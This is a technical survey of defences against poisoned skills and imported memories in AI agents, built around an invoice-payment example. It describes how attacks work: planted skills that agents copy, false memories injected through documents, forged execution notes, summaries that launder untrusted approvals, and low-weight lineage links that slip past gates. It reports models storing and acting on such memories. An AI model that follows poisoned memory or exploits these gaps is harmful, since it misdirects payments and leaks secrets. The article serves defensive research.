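How much is lost by promoting nothing depends on how useful agents' own skills are, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills people had selected for each task raised agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills an agent had written lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills. The agent had to write these skills before anyone had attempted the task, which is harder than recording a method that has just worked.

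*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of tasks that need skills, agents did better with skills they had created than with none, and better still with skills written by people.

Letting an agent revise good skills unsupervised can also make them worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote expert skills without trying them on any task. After thirty rounds, scores on SkillsBench had fallen by an average of 15 points. The models first dropped the knowledge they wouldn't have written by themselves, which was much of what made the skills valuable.

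Most companies, then, probably lose little by keeping an agent's skills in quarantine by default. The manufacturer could promote the few that a person has reviewed and that clearly improve A's work in a test with and without the skill. It needs the review as well as the test because a good test result shows that "match-invoices" is useful, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns against treating usefulness as permission for wider use.

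The software should also record which skills were in A's context when it wrote a new one. If "invoice-reader" later turns out to be malicious, the manufacturer can find "match-invoices" and anything A wrote after reading it. The same survey found little research on repairing such descendants.

### A standing instruction

Wu and colleagues also tried a defence that uses far fewer resources. They gave the language model a short permanent instruction to write only the code that the user's task needs, with a warning that retrieved skills may be compromised.

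In the main experiment, this reduced the copying rate from 20.3–41.8% to at most 1.8%, and none of the malicious code ran. The highest remaining rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. The agents finished about as many tasks as before. The rate at which they copied harmless code also fell, by up to 11.7 percentage points, which could matter to a team that wants its tools to share common parts.

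The instruction has to say what the agent should leave out. A shortened version and a paraphrase worked equally well, but general warnings to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%.

Similar instructions did less well in *EvoSkill Injection* (2026), which tested two that asked agents to check skills and resolve conflicts between them while answering a user. The agents gave fewer harmful answers, but they refused more often and kept creating and storing malicious skills. Timing may explain the difference, since the instruction from Wu and colleagues applies while the agent is writing the skill.

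Wu and colleagues rewrote their planted skills in several ways to get around the instruction, but DeepSeek's rate stayed at or below 1.3%. They didn't test a skill optimised against the instruction's exact text, which is a realistic attack because they published the text for others to use. The language model may also fail to follow the instruction, as with any other rule in a prompt.

It makes sense to use both the instruction and the two-level library, because they fail in different places. The instruction lowers *c*, which also makes the first copy less likely. The library can't do that, but it keeps the new skill out of later tasks if the agent copies the code anyway.

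## Who wrote an imported memory and what it may authorise

The supplier's notice about its new bank account can stay in agent A's memory for months without affecting anything. It contains no program, and its effect depends on what somebody later asks A to do. A can quote the notice with little risk when an employee asks which suppliers have changed banks, but if the employee asks A to pay an invoice, A uses the notice to determine where to send the money.

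Memory entries also don't stay separate the way skills do. Agents summarise what they have stored, and one sentence of a summary may combine something an employee wrote with something a stranger sent. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) adds that a retrieved item may be a fact, a preference, a warning or a policy, while the surrounding software may treat them all as text. The supplier's notice, for example, mixes a claim with a permission. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security in *Clawed and Dangerous* and found that the work on attacks was fairly mature but the work on the integrity of stored memory was weak.

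### Moving memories from one agent to another

Agent frameworks have no common format for memories, as *memorywire* (2026) points out. Gemini's import feature gets around this by having the user paste in text, which loses any record of where each statement came from. In *Portable Agent Memory*, Ravindran (2026) proposes a file format that keeps this record. It sorts entries into events, facts, procedures, current goals, and the agent's identity and preferences. Each entry's identifier is a hash of its content, its date and the identifiers of the entries it came from.

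Suppose B received an email about the new account and stored it as entry *e*₁. B stored the account number as entry *e*₂, whose parent is *e*₁. If somebody rewrites the email, the identifier of *e*₁ changes and the link from *e*₂ no longer matches it. A forger could recompute both identifiers, so B's operator also signs a hash of the whole file.

B can share part of its memory, but sharing an entry also shares all its ancestors, the entries it was derived from. This helps the manufacturer see that the account number came from an email, but it could be awkward for the supplier if an ancestor mentions another customer. Signed access tokens set what the recipient may do. For example, a token might let the recipient read the entries and derive new ones but not pass them on.

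A different agent, running on a different model, then loads the file in seven steps:

1. It checks the hashes, the links and the signature.
2. It removes entries that its access token doesn't cover.
3. It scores each entry's relevance to the current task.
4. It keeps entries that score at least 0.7 in full, summarises those between 0.3 and 0.7, and drops the rest.
5. It formats the result for its own model.
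6. It wraps the text in a notice saying that this is recalled data and contains no instructions, and defuses known injection phrases.
7. It places the text after the operator's instructions and before the user's material.

In a pilot with 50 tasks and models that are now old, the second agent was on average 84–88% as successful as the first. Without the memory file, it managed 35%. All 200 attempted prompt injections failed.

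The format is less useful for deciding whom to trust. One signature covers the whole file, so it shows that B's operator vouches for the collection but doesn't show who wrote each entry. B also compiles the lists of parents and may have left one out. The hashes prove only that the listed parents haven't changed. Step 4 can also merge entries that step 1 has just verified separately.

The notice in step 6 has a different weakness because it tells the model to treat the entries as facts. That is sensible protection against hidden orders, but poor advice when an entry contains a false account number. The manufacturer can use B's record to lower its trust in an entry, for instance if the record shows that the number came from an email, but it shouldn't use the record to raise that trust.

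*MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of several agents, gives each claim a status and a validity period, and uses a trust hierarchy to decide which entries to admit. The receiver must still decide what an admitted entry can justify.

### How MemLineage passes on distrust

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, attach a signature to every entry instead of to the file. Their system, MemLineage, handles an entry as follows:

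1. The writer signs the entry with its own key. The signature covers the content, the writer's identity, hashes of the source material and of the writer's context, the trust level, the parents and the date.
2. The system adds the entry to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history.
3. When a search returns the entry, the system checks the signature and the log, and drops the entry if either check fails.
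4. It works out the trust level from the entry's ancestors and labels the text with it.
5. When the agent tries to do something sensitive, such as pay someone, a gate reads the labels and decides whether to allow it.

There are four levels. Level 0 covers users' requests and entries stored with users' authorisation. Level 1 covers entries derived from trusted ones, and level 2 covers entries with untrusted ancestors. Level 3 covers web pages, outside documents and messages from agents on machines the operator doesn't control. B's notice is therefore level 3, even if its signature is valid.

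Each link from a parent *p* to a new entry *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The distrust level of *c* is

*d*(*c*) = max { *d*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ },

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The worst parent counts, provided its link is strong enough. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link on a path from an untrusted entry is stronger than τ, the entry at the end is untrusted too. The proof applies the formula one link at a time, so the number of summaries or sessions in between makes no difference.

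### Why A can't pay the new account

Suppose A's memory contains two trusted entries about the supplier. A warehouse employee recorded that order 77 arrived complete on 3 November, and the accounts manager recorded that the company pays this supplier 30 days after delivery. A combines both entries and B's notice into one summary: "Order 77 arrived. Pay the supplier by 3 December, to its new account. Pre-approved."

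A writes and signs the summary itself, so a signature check finds an authentic entry from the company's own agent. The lineage graph looks like this, with the distrust levels in brackets:

```
delivery of order 77 (0) ──┐
payment terms (0) ─────────┼──> A's summary (3) ──> payment: blocked
B's account notice (3) ────┘
```

MemLineage's simplest setting gives every entry from the preceding search a weight of 1. The summary's level is then max(0, 0, 3) = 3. Weeks later, an employee asks A to settle order 77. A finds the summary and proposes a payment to the new account. The gate sees that the account number comes from a level 3 entry and can respond in several ways:

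| Response | What happens to this payment |
|---|---|
| Deny | A can't pay |
| Ask | A waits for an employee to decide |
| Strip and retry | The system removes the summary from A's context and A tries again, now without the delivery date and payment terms |
| Repair and retry | The system replaces the account number with one from a source allowed to supply it, such as the company's supplier register |

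The fifth response, allowing the payment, applies only if no untrusted entry supports it. If the notice is fraudulent, repair is the most convenient option for the company. But if the supplier really has changed banks, repair sends the money to the old account, so asking a person is better for a change of account.

### What the experiments found

Ouyang and Hou first ran three kinds of attack against a scripted agent:

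| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry under the agent's own key | Poison that arrived through a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and log | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

This test used no live model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often real attacks would succeed. In a second test, real models summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

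They also tried six attacks on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Only one succeeded against an undefended agent with its normal settings. They then made the agent trust any records that its tools returned:

| Response of the gate | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
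| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Repair did as well as stripping with far fewer blocked calls, but the test software took the correct payment details from the benchmark's answer key. A real company would need a reliable register of those details. MemLineage writes or verifies an entry in well under a millisecond, so speed isn't an obstacle.

MemLineage's weak point is its links between entries, because it treats a new entry as trusted if no parent has a link stronger than τ. Ouyang and Hou call this conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor, but for a payment gate it is permissive. In their tests, a harmful action went through when the untrusted parent was missing from the record, and when the parent's link had a weight of 0.2 and τ was 0.3.

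If a language model estimates the weights, low weights are more likely in long chains. Suppose it gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each further link 70% of the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the system drops the distrust at that link. A higher threshold therefore makes the system less strict.

A stricter setting blocked all three failures by lowering the threshold and blocking sensitive actions based on an entry without parents. It also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which a user had stored a direct instruction to send an email.

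The simplest setting may have another gap. According to Ouyang and Hou, the software automatically takes the results of the latest memory search as the parents of the next entry. If A found B's notice in one search, ran another search and then wrote the summary, the notice would still be in A's context but not among the summary's parents. Linking the summary to everything in the context would be safer.

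### Authority that depends on origin

A month later, Louck (2026) argued in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that an entry's authority shouldn't depend on its wording or on links that an attacker can break. An untrusted entry can stop being treated as untrusted when the agent paraphrases it, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several untrusted entries agree with one another.

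Louck's system records the channel each entry came through and fixes the entry's authority on arrival. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions, the agent's own notes can inform it, and outside material can't justify any action. A note inherits the lowest authority among its sources, and a tool's output inherits the lowest authority among the inputs of that call.

When A proposes a payment, the gate goes through these steps:

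1. It identifies the value that matters, here the account number.
2. If no untrusted entry suggested that number, it allows the payment.
3. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, it also allows the payment. The company's bank and its supplier register might count, but two copies of the supplier's email wouldn't.
4. Otherwise it looks for a new approval from the user for this exact tool, account and amount. The approval works once, and changing the account makes it invalid.
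5. If there is no such approval, it refuses.

MemLineage has no equivalent of step 3. It can accept a value from an approved source, but independent confirmations don't raise an outside entry's standing.

Louck checked the rule with TLC, a program that examines every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots, allowed up to two sessions and required two confirmations. TLC examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an untrusted entry caused a consequential action without confirmation or approval. When Louck replaced the rule with one that relied on wording or on breakable links, TLC found a violation in which an agent stored an untrusted entry, paraphrased it and then acted on it.

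TLC also verified that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, even from safe states the system would never reach. Louck argues by hand that this extends the result to any number of entries and sessions. That argument looks sound, but TLC didn't check it.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The system labels every origin correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, its messages get the wrong label.
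- The confirming sources are independent. In a test with two separately compromised sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. When the two shared an upstream provider, the system counted them as one and blocked every attack.
- Nobody has compromised the channel for user approvals.
- The system knows which entry the account number came from. An agent that pieces a number together from several fragments could defeat this.

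Louck's model excludes memory shared between agents and answers that only mislead the user. When agent A imports memory from agent B, the manufacturer can label everything from B as outside material and ignore B's own labels. The guarantee then covers what happens inside A's memory.

A tool that stores data can make untrusted data appear trusted. If A saves B's account number in the supplier register and looks it up a month later, the lookup's only input is the supplier's name, which is trusted. The rule as described would therefore treat the returned number as trusted too. The register can be used to confirm an account number only if A can't write to it.

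In tests with eight models, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of disguised ones succeeded against an undefended agent. None succeeded against Louck's system, which also allowed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. A MemLineage-style defence stopped the direct attacks but let through 47% of the disguised ones.

That last figure is for Louck's own imitation of MemLineage, in which a paraphrase breaks the link to the source and the gate then treats the entry as trusted. MemLineage's simplest setting should keep the link if the source was in the latest search. Trusted tools that repeat untrusted content are a more serious problem for lineage. When Louck set the imitation to reject every entry of unclear origin, paraphrases no longer worked, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded.

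### Evidence and permission

A simpler rule lets an agent use memory as evidence but never as permission. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to files that one session leaves for another. Under this rule, an agent may use a file as material, but requests and approvals written in the file can't extend what the user authorised.

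Under this rule, A has to ignore the word "pre-approved" whoever signed it. No analysis of ancestors is necessary, and a lost link can't create a permission. But the rule says nothing about whether A may use the account number. The three rules differ as follows:

| Situation | MemLineage | Origin-bound authority | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee stored an instruction to pay the rent every month | Allows the payment | Allows the payment | Needs permission from a current request or a policy |
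| The supplier's notice says payments are pre-approved | Doesn't accept this as a reason to pay | Doesn't accept it | Doesn't accept it |
| An employee orders a payment, and the account number comes from the notice | Refuses, asks, or uses the registered number | Needs two confirmations or approval of that account | Allows the payment |
| An employee asks what the supplier said about its bank | Answers | Answers | Answers |

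The simple rule allows the fraud in the running example (third row) because the employee did authorise a payment and A took only one detail from memory. The rule also interrupts harmless standing orders (first row), which the other two rules allow.

The manufacturer could combine them. Permission to pay would come only from a current request or a written company policy, and the account number only from a source named in the policy. A could still learn from memory that an account may have changed and that somebody should look into it.

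A system that treats memory as evidence can also keep suspicious entries. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) distinguishes whether a system still has a memory, whether a change to it was authorised, whether anyone tampered with it and whether it is true. Signatures and hashes help with the first three. Saidi's system therefore keeps suspected poison under a signed label that later evidence can reverse. In a test with 100 questions, poisoned passages reached the top five search results for 94 when the system ignored the labels and for none when it used them. The detector relied partly on a pattern in how the benchmark's poison was written, so it would probably miss more poison elsewhere.

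### Provenance lost in a summary

An agent can lose provenance before anything reaches the memory store, when its software condenses a long conversation into a summary.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine coding agents. Five turn the conversation into one plain text before summarising it, and four keep a separate field for who said what. Dabirsiaghi placed a false approval in material that the agent read, and counted how often the summary presented it as the user's instruction. This happened in 87–100% of tests with the first group and never with the second, which includes Codex and Gemini CLI. Each agent was tested only 15 times, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

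Once the false approval was in the summary, agents in a small test acted on it as often as on a real one. They acted on each in five out of five runs when the conversation was short and in two out of five when it was very long. The false approval was about as common in the summaries after five rounds of condensing as after the first.

The best fix is to keep the speaker's identity in a separate field all the way to the summarising model. Where that isn't possible, the software can compare everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user said. Dabirsiaghi's version of this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. Requiring an exact match caught nearly all of them but rejected at least 72% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

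Labels for imported memories should also be stored outside the summary an agent writes when it condenses its context. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found that summaries dropped all ten planted facts the first time the agent condensed its context, while a separate store delivered all of them through 138 rounds. The test was small and used ordinary facts, but there is no obvious reason a label such as "this came from the supplier" would survive better. A lineage system should therefore store the condensed context as its own entry and list everything that went into it as its parents.

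### Restoring provenance when a later session reads a file

Agents also pass on information through reports, spreadsheets and databases, which usually have no field for provenance. In October 2026, Liao, Pan and colleagues proposed SkillRelayGuard, which restores the provenance record when a later session opens such a file. That session has the files but not the earlier conversation, so it is in much the same position as a different agent.

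1. At the end of a session, a separate model works out which skills influenced which files. It has to cite the skill's text, the tool call and the resulting change, and a program checks that the cited material exists.
2. The system stores this record, with a hash of each file, where the agent can't write.
3. When a later session opens the file, the system adds the record to the agent's context, with a reminder that the file can't grant permissions.
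4. Before the agent submits something through a monitored tool, a separate reviewer compares the request with the user's task and the original documents. It advises the agent, which makes the final decision.

The researchers tested this on 270 cases in which one malicious skill planted material in a file and another used it in a later session. Across three agents, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed rose from 79.6% to 87.5%.

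A further test with one of the agents separated the two parts:

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| Restored provenance only | 73.3% |
| Review before the action only | 25.9% |
| Both | 17.4% |

Telling the model where a file came from had little effect by itself. Most of the effect came from the reviewer, although it could also consult the provenance records. This suggests that provenance is more useful to whatever checks an action than to the agent that proposes it. It is also evidence against relying on labels that only the working model reads, like the notice in Portable Agent Memory.

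SkillRelayGuard used only 4.3% of all tokens but took 40% of the running time, about 90 seconds per case. The agent could also proceed against the reviewer's advice. For payments, the manufacturer should require final approval from a gate or a person.

### When most entries have an outside ancestor

All these systems have trouble with an agent like A, whose job is to read what outsiders send. Suppose 10% of its original entries come from outside and each summary combines five entries chosen at random. The share of summaries with an outside ancestor is

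1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If A then summarises five of those summaries at a time, the share labelled untrusted rises to 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%. Real entries aren't independent, but the share still tends to rise. After a few rounds almost everything is labelled untrusted, and the label no longer separates the supplier's notice from the company's own payment terms.

A gate that blocks every sensitive action whenever the context contains untrusted material would then stop nearly all of A's work. Ouyang and Hou tried such a gate on 13 legitimate actions whose context contained both trusted and untrusted material, and it allowed none of them. Rules for individual details, such as the recipient or the amount, allowed nine by accepting details with a trusted source or replacing those without one. The other four presumably had no trusted value to use.

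Louck's results also show that being able to regain trust by confirming outside information helps the system complete more tasks. Without that option, it still blocked every attack, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 96% to 77%. Requiring more confirmations means that a person has to approve more actions, for example when a value has two trusted sources but the rule requires three. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist in ordinary business, and for many small suppliers there may be only one.

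The manufacturer's workload depends mostly on what it asks people to approve. If A pays 200 invoices a day and the gate requires approval for any payment with an outside ancestor, an employee gets about 200 requests a day, as with an unverified skill. If the gate checks only the account number against the supplier register, it requires approval only when the number is new. With one change per hundred invoices, the employee gets two requests a day and has time to phone the supplier about each.

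A could also store the delivery, the payment terms and the account number as three separate fields, each with its own parents, instead of writing one summary. Only the account number would then be untrusted. But a mistake in assigning the parents could hide an outside source, so a program should copy the fields from the original entries without having a model rewrite them.

After confirming the new account by phone, the employee can enter it in the register under their own name. That gives the number a trusted origin without changing the label on B's notice.

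## Whether what an imported memory says is true

Labels and gates can stop agent A from acting on the supplier's notice, but somebody still has to find out whether the supplier has a new bank account. Agent B was authorised to sign the notice, but its signature would be just as valid if B had believed a forged email, or if an attacker had taken over B or a plugin that writes to B's memory. The notice could also be wrong because B's operator mistyped the number, or because the supplier changed banks again after B signed it.

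### How often agents store and use false memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an outsider can deceive an honest agent. They added text to ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. They tested 700 combinations of document and false memory, 500 with memories about the assistant's conversations and 200 with memories about its actions, such as how it handles files.

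In a second experiment, they placed 400 of the false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. The table shows how often models that manage their own memory stored a false entry, and how often they acted on one that they had retrieved for a related request:

| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, action | Acted on, conversation | Acted on, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
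| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best at refusing to store false memories about actions. But once such a memory was stored and a search retrieved it, the model acted on it 60% of the time. This is a problem for imports, because they can add memories to the store without the agent deciding whether to save them.

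Depending on the model, 3–66% of the attacks on actions succeeded from start to finish, from storing the false memory to acting on it, when the later request was related. The researchers had optimised these attacks by automated search. With a simpler attack, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored less than 5% of the false memories. The surrounding software also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

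Standing instructions helped some models much more than others. The best instruction cut the rate at which Kimi stored conversation memories to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that instruction brought the rate back up to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini stored none under either attack.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted harmful rules directly in the memory files of Claude Code and Codex, which is closer to what happens with an import. They gave each agent an ordinary task and counted how often it followed the rule in ten trials:

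| Planted rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose a private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install an outdated package with known flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The two stronger models never exposed the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like normal project setup. GPT-5.2 didn't install it, but this apparently wasn't out of caution, since in one case it copied the rule into the project's most trusted file.

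An agent can refuse to follow a rule in its memory file and still leave the rule there. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time but left the rule in the file in all ten trials. It also left the credit card rule in place in nine of ten. In one example it identified that rule as an attack and asked the user whether to delete it. A weaker model that later reads the same file may follow the rules left there.

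On the positive side, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make the agents overwrite these files using outside content.

Newer models still have trouble with bad memories. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tested three of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, with memory files that discouraged security checks in code. Some agents recognised the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code. A system therefore can't rely on the working agent to notice and disregard a false memory.

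### What there is to check

Different kinds of memory need different tests:

| Kind | Example | What makes it correct | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of an event | "Order 77 arrived on 3 November" | It happened | A log that the writer of the memory can't alter |
| Fact about the world | "The supplier's account number is …" | It is still the case | An independent source, with a date for checking again |
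| Preference | "The accounts manager wants reports by email" | The person wants it | Asking that person |
| Advice | "Check the currency before the total" | It leads to better results | Trial tasks with and without it |

Preferences and advice often look alike in memory because both tell the agent how to behave. The supplier's notice contains an event (the change of bank), a fact (the new account number) and a permission to pay, which the supplier can't give. The notice is easier to check once the system has split it into these parts.

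### Checking events against a log

An agent may skip a safety check because its memory contains a note that it has already done it. An attacker can forge such notes. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, therefore compare them with a separate log of what the agent actually did. Suppose the safety check is a phone call to any supplier that changes its bank account. Their system, PoEM, would work like this:

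1. After the call, the trusted software that carries out A's actions adds an event to the log, with the action, its subject and a step number. Neither A's model nor its plugins can write to this log.
2. The software computes a code for the event from its contents, the previous event's code and a secret key.
3. Later, A finds a note in its memory that someone has already made the call, and proposes to skip it.
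4. A small program verifies the codes and looks for a logged call about the same subject.
5. If it finds one, A may skip the call. Otherwise the call has to take place.

The code for event *i* is

*mᵢ* = HMAC(*k*, *aᵢ* ‖ *xᵢ* ‖ *sᵢ* ‖ *mᵢ*₋₁),

where *a* is the action, *x* the subject, *s* the step number and *k* the secret key. The symbol ‖ means joining the values together, and HMAC is a kind of hash that nobody can compute without the key. Because each code depends on the one before it, an attacker can't change an old event without breaking the chain.

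Rahman and Kim tested PoEM in three settings: adding medical records, answering questions and making purchases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the forged notes avoided suspicious wording:

| Defence | Forged notes that led to a skipped check | Legitimate skips still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 67% |
| Anomaly detection | 85% | 100% |
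| Signatures | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the check | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

Signatures gave no protection because the simulated attacker controlled a plugin authorised to write to memory, so the forged notes carried valid signatures. The anomaly detector compared each note's words with the agent's earlier notes, and many forgeries looked as ordinary as genuine notes. The detector was a simple stand-in for published ones, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

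The three models in the test are old, but PoEM's decision doesn't depend on the model. Checking a log of 1,000 events took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for one call to the model.

PoEM can only confirm events that the operator's own software recorded. If B's memory contains the claim "we confirmed this number with our bank", the event took place outside the manufacturer's systems, so PoEM cannot confirm it. B could send its own log, but the manufacturer would need B's secret key to verify the log's codes, and anyone with that key can also forge them. B could sign the log instead, but then the manufacturer would again have to trust whoever controls B.

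Neither an account number nor a judgement such as "this supplier is reliable" is an event. If A uses that judgement to justify skipping the phone call, PoEM still requires the call. But nothing stops A from using it to justify an action PoEM doesn't guard, such as raising the supplier's credit limit.

A logged event can also be too old or too general. Rahman and Kim note that PoEM lets one event justify skipping the same check indefinitely. If the log lists only the supplier as the subject, last year's call about the old account would excuse A from calling about the new one. The manufacturer should include the account number in the subject and set an expiry date for the event.

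Even a set of true records can mislead. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemForm* that changing which genuine records an agent kept, or the order in which it processed them, could lead it to worse decisions. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For instance, B could send ten true records of punctual deliveries and leave out four late ones. All ten would match the manufacturer's delivery log, so to find the omission the checking service should compare the set with every delivery logged in the period.

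### Comparing a fact with other memories

A-MemGuard, a defence by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, looks for memories that lead to different conclusions from the rest. It starts from the observation that many harmful entries look innocent when someone reads them individually. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MAFIA*, found that a language model screening new entries one at a time caught at most 7.4% of those designed to get past it. For each request, A-MemGuard proceeds as follows:

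1. It retrieves several related memories, four in the main experiments.
2. The model reasons about the request once for each memory, using only that memory.
3. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them.
4. It compares the chains and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the others.
5. It stores the discarded reasoning as a "lesson". If a later plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

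A-MemGuard does this while the agent is working, but a checking service could run the same comparison on a quarantined entry using made-up requests.

In tests with an agent that handles medical records, every attack succeeded without a defence, and 6–36% succeeded with A-MemGuard. On a question-answering task, A-MemGuard reduced the attack success rate only from 28–54% to 18–43%. In one medical setup, comparing eight memories instead of two cut the rate from 42% to 4%.

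These tests used GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, so the rates may be different for current models.

Comparison doesn't work well when a supplier changes its bank account. Suppose A has three memories with the old account number and one with the new number. When an employee asks where to pay the supplier, three chains lead to the old account and one to the new. A-MemGuard would probably discard the new number whether it was forged or genuine, because a genuine change also conflicts with older memories.

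A forger can also reverse the majority by sending five notices with the same false number. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when consistent forgeries outnumber genuine entries. Wei and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a later system that rests on the same assumption. DREAM slightly disturbs each memory's position in the search index and gradually reduces the weight of those that react unusually. It is up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard, but a memory's position in the index doesn't show whether what it says, such as who owns a bank account, is true.

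Counting sources instead of entries, as Louck's gate does, would help against repeated notices. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for coordinated attacks in the entries' metadata, because existing defences examine only the content. If five notices came from the same mailbox within a minute, the manufacturer should treat them as one source.

### Trust scores for writers

A system can also judge an entry by its writer's record. *SuperLocalMemory* gives each writer the score

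trust = α / (α + β),

where good behaviour raises α and bad behaviour raises β. In its tests, writers start with α = 2 and β = 1, a score of 0.667. If a writer's score falls below 0.3, the system stops it from writing or deleting memories.

In a simulation with 200 operations per writer, harmless writers reached a score of 0.945 and a consistently malicious one fell to 0.048. Another writer behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding false entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, just low enough for a block.

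The system therefore blocked the writer late. A score of 0.902 with β at 1 means that α was about 9.2. With that α, the score crossed the blocking threshold when β reached about 21.5 and fell to 0.249 when β reached about 27.7. If every bad operation counted equally, the writer completed about 77 of its 100 bad operations before the block.

A fraudster needs only one false account number. The supplier may have sent hundreds of correct invoices, so B would have an excellent score when it accepted the forged email. The score also depends on the system recognising bad entries, partly by whether they contradict earlier ones, which would count against an honest supplier that changes banks.

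Trust scores are more useful for limiting writers that make many mistakes. They can also help a reviewer decide what to examine first, but the reviewer should still check a new account number, even if it comes from a writer with a high score.

### Calling the supplier

An employee can settle the matter by phoning the supplier on the number the manufacturer already has on file. To see why this works better than the other tests, compare how each result changes the odds that the notice is genuine:

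odds after the test = odds before × P(result | genuine) / P(result | false).

Suppose four in five notices of a new account number are genuine, so the odds that a notice is genuine are 4 to 1. Agent B signs its notice validly even if it believed a forged email, so a valid signature is equally likely whether the notice is genuine or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Comparing the notice with older memories also leaves the odds unchanged, because a new number disagrees with them whether or not it is genuine.

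Suppose the supplier confirms 98% of genuine changes over the phone and, through carelessness, 2% of false ones. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the notice is true by 49, to 196 to 1. A denial makes the odds about 12 to 1 that it is false. These percentages are invented, but the call will be a better test than the others as long as the supplier is much more likely to confirm a real change than a false one.

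The employee must take the phone number from a record that predates the notice and that A can't edit, because a number in the notice may reach a forger. If the supplier's phone number also changed recently, the employee should confirm that change first.

The person who answers also needs a source other than B, because a clerk who looks up the account in B's memory would read out the same false number. It is better to ask for the number on the supplier's latest bank statement without reading out the one in the notice, since a busy clerk might confirm that number without checking.

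The call exposes a forged email or a thief who has taken over the supplier's online account. It doesn't expose a dishonest supplier, which would truthfully confirm that the bank account is its own. To detect that, the manufacturer has to compare the invoices with what it ordered and received.

After a successful call, the approval should cover only the payment tool and this account number. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a system called PerMIT whose confirmations are similarly limited.

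### Asking people and testing advice

The best way to check a preference is to ask the person who holds it. When users move their memories to Gemini from another assistant, they can read the list and delete anything wrong. The supplier's agent is not an authority on what the manufacturer's accounts manager wants, so A should ask the manager before using an imported preference.

A preference that is right for one person may also be wrong for others. The same survey describes MAPLE-Guard, which rechecks an entry when it moves from one agent's private memory to a shared store.

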